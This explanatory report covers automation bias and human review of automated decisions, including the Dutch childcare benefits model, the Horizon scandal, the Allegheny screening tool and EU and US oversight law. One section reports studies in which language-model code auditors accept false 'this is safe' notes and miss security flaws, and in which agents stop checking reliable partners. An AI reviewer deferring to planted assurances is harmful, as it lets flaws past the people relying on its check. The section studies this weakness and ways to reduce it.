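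In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could choose to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often than matched participants without the option, and they did not reject correct advice more often. This held only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. People who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with, and matching may not remove that difference. Overall, participants with the option did not clearly do better than those without it.

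### When one aid fails, do people distrust the others?

Operators with several aids also have to decide what one aid's failure means for the rest. David Keller and Stephen Rice studied this in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes how their participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. People tended to treat the two aids as one system, so an unreliable aid reduced their trust in a perfect one.

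The study was small and used only two gauges, so a single bad aid made up half the system. Later experiments by Rice and other colleagues therefore used four gauges and then eight. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, one of the eight aids was only 70% reliable, and distrust still spread to the others. It spread more when the bad aid gave false alarms than when it missed faults.

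The effect isn't universal. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites earlier experiments by Lee and Moray in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant lost trust only in the part that failed. Those participants practised over several days, whereas most participants in later experiments had less than an hour.

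In their own experiment, Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation then became only 60% reliable in the living room but stayed perfectly reliable in the other three rooms. When all the rooms shared one voice, trust in the living-room automation fell, but average trust in the automation in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65 out of 100. When each room had a different voice, trust in the other rooms' automation hardly changed. One aid's failure can therefore raise trust in other aids as well as lower it. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often the students used the automation, so the changes in reported trust may matter little in practice.

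People may generalise about AI more readily than about other people. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants, who read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI system's failure affected opinions of other AI systems more than a human official's failure affected opinions of other officials.

Extending distrust from one aid to the others was a mistake in the gauge experiments, where the aids failed separately, but it would be reasonable at the hospital, where programs read the same form. A pharmacist who discovers that one program misread a weight in pounds should doubt every other program that reads that form, but has no new reason to doubt one that checks for drug interactions without using the weight. The pharmacist needs to know what the programs share to decide which others to doubt.

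### An AI reviewer between the tool and the person

Some organisations have an AI system review another tool's output before a person sees it. If the reviewing system is given the tool's conclusion before assessing the output itself, its approval may partly repeat that conclusion.

Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with language models that audit computer code for security flaws. The models received notes in the style of a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, for instance that the code checked a number before using it, or false alarms that a repaired function still lacked its check. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

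False assurances did the most harm. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any configuration, and deepseek-chat cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%).

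The models' answers suggest this happened because they usually responded to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it, but tended to stop looking when given an assurance. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms. So it could recognise most false assurances but did not check for them. The pharmacist who took the lack of an allergy warning as an all-clear made a similar mistake.

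Suppose a scanner wrongly marks 100 flawed functions as safe. At deepseek-chat's rates, the reviewer would catch 64 of them, and the other 36 would reach a programmer marked as safe by both systems. The programmer would be wrong to treat the two approvals as independent, but without the reviewer, all 100 functions would have arrived marked as safe. A reviewer that defers to the scanner can therefore still be useful if the programmer can handle its false alarms. Even with true notes, deepseek-chat wrongly flagged about a third of the repaired functions.

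Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection by 18 points in the first test, but by only 7 points on new code, which could be chance. It worked better to check every claim in a separate step and then show the reviewer which ones had failed. This raised detection from 54% to 66% in a test on unseen code, although a second model gained only half as much, which could also be chance. The extra step doubles the number of calls to the model.

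Liu and Gao made up the false notes so that a reader could disprove them from the function alone. A scanner's real errors may be harder to spot. They also tested models from only four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI), and most of the models had extended reasoning switched off. The rates may therefore not hold for other reviewers.

A reviewer may also check less as a tool builds a good record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% once a partner had proved reliable. This can be sensible, as it can be for human operators. Models that kept checking everything spent more effort and were more likely to fail by never reaching a decision.

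### Why disagreement is still useful

Correlated errors make agreement less informative, but not disagreement. In the example of two programs that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 prescriptions, the first program is wrong in half of all disagreements, whether r is 0, 0.2 or 0.5. That is five times its overall error rate, so a disagreement is a strong reason to open the ward chart. However, a higher r means that disagreements reveal fewer errors. A pharmacist who correctly resolved every disagreement would catch 90 of the first program's 100 errors if r were 0, but only 45 if r were 0.5.

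When models disagree, checking the evidence is more useful than taking the majority answer. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. A lawyer who looked up the statute whenever the models disagreed could find the right answer to many of the questions the majority got wrong.

Systems that fail for different reasons do catch each other's errors. Boeing's revised software for the 737 MAX compares two sensors because a fault in one seldom affects the other. Language models with different instructions can also check each other usefully. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested models on radiology descriptions that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem. When asked to assess the nodule in detail, four models mentioned the other problem in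 only 8 to 53% of cases, though they nearly always reported it when asked for all significant findings. A separate critic with open-ended instructions restored every omitted finding in 24 test scenarios. That is encouraging, but the scenarios were artificial, and a critic that missed one finding in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

Choosing a different kind of model can also help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of the smaller, freely available ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, despite sharing many errors, so having independent errors doesn't always make up for lower accuracy.

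A second program that reads the ward chart would probably give the hospital a better check than a more accurate one that reads the admission form. The hospital could also have its pharmacists check a random 100 prescriptions on which the two programs agree. If each program is wrong 10% of the time, the pharmacists should find about one error if the programs' errors are independent (r = 0) and about six if r is 0.5. They would find three or more roughly 95% of the time if r is 0.5, but about 12% of the time if r is 0.

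## Caseworkers, workloads and the law on human review

A pharmacist who finds an error in a dose that two programs have marked as safe still has to overrule them. If the hospital requires a written reason and a senior colleague's signature to reject a dose, but nothing to approve one, approving is quicker. It may also be safer for the pharmacist, who can point to the programs after a wrong approval but has to take sole blame for a wrong rejection.

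### The price of disagreeing

A rule like the one for when to check describes this choice. Let q be the operator's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. Overriding costs w in paperwork, plus b in blame if the system was right after all. Following costs a in blame if the system was wrong. An operator who considers only these costs will override when q × a is greater than w + (1 − q) × b, which means when

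q > (w + b) ÷ (a + b)

The table applies this to three imaginary benefits offices whose caseworkers see a computer's risk score.

| Office | Paperwork (w) | Blame for a wrong override (b) | Blame for following a wrong score (a) | Caseworkers override if the score is more likely to be wrong than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no form | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Equal blame, a form for each override | 4 | 10 | 10 | 70% |
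| The same form, less blame for following | 4 | 10 | 5 | 93% |

In the third office, a caseworker who is 90% sure that a score is wrong will still follow it. Someone counting accepted errors would record this as automation bias, even though the caseworker correctly judged the score to be wrong. More information about the system would rarely change the decision. Real caseworkers also care about the people in their files, so they would probably override scores more often than this.

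Some offices deliberately make one kind of override harder. A child-protection office may want a supervisor to approve any decision to dismiss a high-risk case, because missing abuse is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Other obstacles to overriding are side effects of workload targets. A caseworker who must finish 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, so spending an hour on one doubtful score uses up the time for five files.

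### The Dutch childcare benefits model

An organisation can also leave its staff with nothing to disagree with. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible junior minister to parliament, explains the monthly routine:

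1. The model read the draft decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. It had learned from thousands of earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect.
2. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2.
3. The agency passed the highest-scoring applications to reviewers, as many as they had capacity for.
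4. A reviewer compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile the agency held back the new benefit or the requested increase, sometimes for months.
5. The reviewer's decision later served as another example for the model to learn from.

The model used facts such as income, benefit debts, and the distance between home and nursery. It also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, until October 2018 for childcare benefit and April 2019 for rent benefit. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the thousand highest childcare benefit scores.

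According to the junior minister's letter, caseworkers saw neither the risk score nor the reasons for it, and knew only that they had to check the file. Many accounts of the affair instead describe caseworkers who saw a high risk score without the reasons.

Hiding the score keeps it from swaying reviewers. But reviewers who don't know why files reach them can't notice that the reasons are bad. A reviewer who had seen "not a Dutch national" listed as a risk factor on file after file might have objected. The junior minister similarly concluded that data specialists and reviewers need a way to tell each other what they find.

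#### What the official figures show

The agency selected almost 93,000 applications in this way, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Applicants filed 3,700 objections, about 4% of the total, and 334 appeals. These figures come from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of what happened to people after the model selected them.

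A correction rate of 60 to 70% may overstate how good the model was at finding mistakes, because reviewers also cut benefits when applicants failed to send documents, or when the agency failed to record documents they had sent. Each wrongful cut could then go back into the model as an example of an incorrect application, so the model could have learned partly to find people who had trouble with paperwork.

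The study compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that the agency had selected in other ways. Of the 600 childcare applicants the model had selected, reviewers asked 448 for documents, and 221 of these replied incompletely or not at all. Reviewers sent a reminder to only 71 of the 221 (32%) before deciding, but in the comparison group they sent reminders to just 14 of 197 (7%). They also telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, more often in the files selected by the model (140 against 83).

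The study found no sign that reviewers treated people more harshly because the model had selected them. This is fair evidence against reviewers deferring to the model, but it is limited because the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable and the agency had also labelled the other comparison group high-risk. The study also did not judge whether any decision was right, so it cannot rule out that reviewers treated everyone badly. Under the strict rules of the time, a small mistake could lead to a very large repayment.

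The model also accounts for only part of the scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 are officially recognised as victims, out of well over 30,000 recognised victims in total. Many of the other victims came under suspicion through separate fraud investigations.

Automation bias is therefore a poor description of what the reviewers did, but complacency describes the managers quite well. They evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results, but according to the junior minister, nobody properly examined its output as a whole until late 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that the model had no statistical correction for bias. More recently, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, told the tax authority to review its selection tools, after the tax authority's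 answers showed that for some of them there was no human intervention, or nobody knew whether there was any.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Unlike the Dutch reviewers, who had no score to doubt, British sub-postmasters could see a figure that they knew was wrong. Sub-postmasters ran local post offices as contractors. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that became Fujitsu Services. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference.

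Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. A sub-postmaster who suspected this could not dispute the figure on the screen. They had to pay the money or accept it as a debt before they could open the next accounting period. Many rang the helpline, and some later said staff had told them nobody else was having the problem.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, rang for help 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer for the trial, and in 2007 the High Court found against him. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 made him bankrupt.

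The law made it hard for people like Castleton to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Sub-postmasters therefore needed evidence that only the other side had. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, but sub-postmasters could see neither the log nor the records of those changes.

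In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued together, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The judge compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to believing that the earth is flat. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. Older accounts give 736 because they leave out cases that other authorities prosecuted. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

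Automation bias may explain some of this. An investigator who had never heard of the bugs might sincerely have trusted the computer's figure over a sub-postmaster's word. But Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation still maintained that the system's data was accurate. People who defend a figure they have reason to doubt are protecting the organisation or themselves, and training on automation bias would not stop them. Engineers could trace the bugs, so the system was not opaque. The sub-postmasters needed the error log and someone with the authority to treat Horizon's figure as disputed.

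### How often staff overrule a score

Regulators and journalists often measure human review by how rarely staff change the computer's answer. Three European systems have well-known figures.

| System | What it did | Share of results that staff changed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Rated prisoners' risk of reoffending | about 3.2% |
| VioGén, Spain | Rated the risk that a violent partner would attack again | about 5% |
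| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland, 2014 to 2019 | Sorted people into three groups that determined what help they could get | 0.58% |

These override rates are low, but the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the system in 30 of them.

| Office | Wrong results from the system | Wrong results overridden | Right results overridden | Errors left |
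|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 3%. Office A has perfect oversight, B misses most of the errors, and C would do better if it never overrode the system.

Some disagreement also does not appear in the figures. Spanish police officers and Catalan prison staff answer many of the questions from which the program calculates its rating. An officer who expects the rating to be too low can change the answer to a doubtful question, and the record will show that the officer accepted the rating. It is also hard to show that a forecast was wrong, because a prisoner rated low-risk who reoffends may be one of the few low-risk prisoners who do.

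The Polish rate is the most suspicious of the three, because a short questionnaire is unlikely to have sorted more than 99% of unemployed people correctly. Clerks probably let many mistakes stand. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, suggested several reasons, including lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Of these, only the belief that the computer was objective is automation bias in the usual sense.

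A high override rate isn't reassuring either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that US judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates. Judges have also often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. Yet some official guidance treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human review isn't real. An office could satisfy such guidance by overriding right answers, as office C does.

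### Screeners who caught faulty scores

Measuring oversight properly requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made that possible. Since August 2016, staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. They decide whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending someone to investigate. If the predicted risk that the child will be taken into care is high enough, the program labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and only a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate.

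The fault made some database searches return zeros, so the program calculated some scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
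| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, other cases | about 30% |

The first two rows show that screeners had some ability to detect false alarms. They rejected the mandatory label in 34% of all cases that had it and in 43% of cases where it was a mistake, though they still investigated most of the mistaken ones. The evidence that they could detect scores that were too low is stronger. Among cases with displayed scores in the same range, screeners were about twice as likely to investigate if the true score was higher. Investigators then offered services to more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners seem to have been right to worry.

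The screeners did take the tool into account. Among cases whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the screen-in rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. Screeners still disagreed about a third of the time when doing so required a supervisor's approval, so extra paperwork does not necessarily make overrides rare.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have calculated with complete data, and most displayed scores were close to the recalculated ones. Screeners could also catch this kind of fault, because a family history missing from the calculation was still in the records they used. If the model itself had been badly designed, the recalculated score would have been wrong too, and comparing the two scores couldn't have shown whether anyone noticed.

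#### What the screeners knew

The screeners apparently knew nothing about the system that would have helped them. Nobody had told them about the fault, and the tool did not explain its scores. But they had the caller's account, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

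Independent evidence can't fully explain this, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong directives. One difference is that screeners had to take the call as part of their job, so they couldn't avoid the other evidence the way the students could avoid the gauges or the pharmacist could avoid the ward chart. The county also told screeners that the score was only one factor in the decision. A sub-postmaster had independent evidence too, the cash in the till, but had no authority to act on it.

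### Do people defer to computers in particular?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second study, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The researchers call this selective adherence.

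The studies reported no evidence of automation bias, but they tested whether people favour algorithms over human experts. Someone who accepts wrong advice equally from both would show no bias on that test, yet would still rely too much on the algorithm. Selective adherence is a separate worry for benefits offices. If a model over-selects a minority, its mistakes may be the ones reviewers are least inclined to question. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, didn't find selective adherence, but it took place soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

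Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on a task closer to their normal work. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system, and gave it a new mark. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggested mark was three points too low. Others saw one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the suggested mark was three points too high.

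| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected less of the harsh error when they thought it came from an AI system. The difference was 0.2 points in the raw averages and 0.3 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), which is the basis for the published figure of 22%. For lenient marks the label made no detectable difference, but that result is imprecise (confidence interval −0.6 to 0.4).

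In both columns, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the right mark, even though they could work it out by counting. This shared error matters more than the label. Some of it is probably anchoring on the number 5, and some may be kindness, since many teachers would hesitate to give a child 2 out of 10. No real pupil received these marks, and the reward for taking part was a 50-cent donation to charity.

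Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to a belief that the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. These results do not support the hope that familiarity with technology protects people.

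Unlike the screeners, the teachers had no evidence beyond what was on the page, but they had everything they needed, so their errors are harder to blame on ignorance of the system. A caseworker checking whether a computer has been too harsh on a claimant is in a similar position, but usually has less time and a less complete file.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems by name. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Four of its articles matter most to operators.

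| Article | What it asks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers must take measures to give their staff enough AI literacy (original text). | February 2025 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to interpret its output. | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. | December 2027 or August 2028 |
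| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The last three were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed replacing Article 4's duty on companies with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Employers therefore need to read the amended wording.

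Article 13 requires much of the information that research on automation bias suggests operators need, including how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. But the instructions go to the deployer, who may not pass them on to the operator. A hospital could receive an excellent manual and leave it with the purchasing department. The pharmacist didn't know about the units for roughly this reason. Articles 14 and 26 partly close this gap by requiring competent oversight, which a person can't provide without knowing the system's limits.

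Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is a modest safeguard, since Skitka's students were aware that their aid could fail. For some biometric systems, the article also requires two people to confirm a match separately, though EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. Separate checks make sense because two people who monitored the same screen together in Skitka's follow-up caught no more errors than one.

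"Authority" and "support" are the terms in Article 26 most relevant to the burdens of disagreeing with a score. An agency that lets caseworkers override a score but gives them 12 minutes per file arguably hasn't supported them. However, the article sets no minimum time and doesn't specify who takes the blame for a wrong override. Courts and regulators will have to decide what the two terms require.

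The Act would probably have covered the Dutch model, because its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. It would not have covered Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software. It also would not cover a dosing program that multiplies a weight by five, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The restriction can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

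### US federal agencies

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test any "high-impact" AI system before use, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. A 2024 memorandum had specifically directed agencies to train operators to combat automation bias.

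These duties resemble the EU's on paper and took effect sooner, but they are weaker because they are White House instructions to federal agencies. A future administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress, and they give a person who loses a benefit no right to sue. The EU Act lists high-risk uses in law, whereas US agencies largely decide which of their systems are high-impact, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its surveillance towers.

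### Green's case against relying on human review

Green thinks such laws can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that the restrictions on computer-only decisions are easy to evade. He also argues that research gives little reason to expect the other two kinds of policy to work, because people are bad at telling which outputs to override.

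Green's second, more original argument is that officials who believe human review makes a system safe may adopt one they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy of COMPAS, but it allowed judges to see the tool's scores when sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and that changing sentences brings back the problems the court was worried about. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion.

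An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 40 of them and introduce 10 new ones, which leaves 70, so the review is imperfect but worthwhile. Now suppose that because there will be a review, the agency buys a cheaper system that makes 200 errors. Reviewers correct the same share, 80, and again add 10, which leaves 130. The public would have been better off with the first system and no review, which would have left 100 errors.

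Human review also provides someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology and the company behind it. When an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. She had been looking at her phone and bore some of the blame, but Uber had assigned her alone to watch a car in which she rarely had to intervene.

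Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false face match. The city's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective's work was poor, but the chief had been using software that he himself said was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not made the decision to use it.

#### Replies to Green

Green's first argument depends on the standard he sets for human review, which is that people can oversee algorithms reliably. They usually can't, but the example of the 100 errors shows that unreliable review can still be better than none. Allegheny's screeners are evidence that it sometimes is, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many errors. Research since his article has found displays that help, including some that make errors quicker to spot. Green expected such improvements but doubted they would solve the problem.

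The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Others include treating people with dignity, giving reasons for a decision, and slowing a process down. A parent who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain the circumstances to a human being, even one who is no more accurate than the computer. These are good reasons to keep human review, but Green doesn't propose abolishing it, and they give an agency no grounds for claiming that the review makes a bad system safe.

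He doesn't have the evidence his second argument needs. In the court case and at the Austrian agency, officials used human review to defend a system, but that doesn't show they would have rejected the system without it. An agency determined to save money might have adopted the system anyway, without reviewers.

Green would instead give institutions more of the responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that people make better decisions with it and can oversee it as planned. The agency could adopt it only after public review and approval. This process would have caught the most obvious weakness in the Dutch arrangement, which was that nobody had tested whether reviewers could correct the model's mistakes without knowing why it had selected a file.

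Institutional review can fail too. The Dutch government told parliament about the model in 2013, as one of its measures against fraud. That year the deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of nationality. After the agency explained the risk rules, he concluded that they were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Nationality stayed in the childcare model for another five years.

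The agency could have checked what happened in practice without inspecting the model's inner workings or retraining any reviewers. Its reviewers already assessed some applications chosen at random. By comparing those with the applications the model selected, the agency could have estimated how many mistakes the model missed and whether the model selected foreign nationals more often than their actual error rate warranted.
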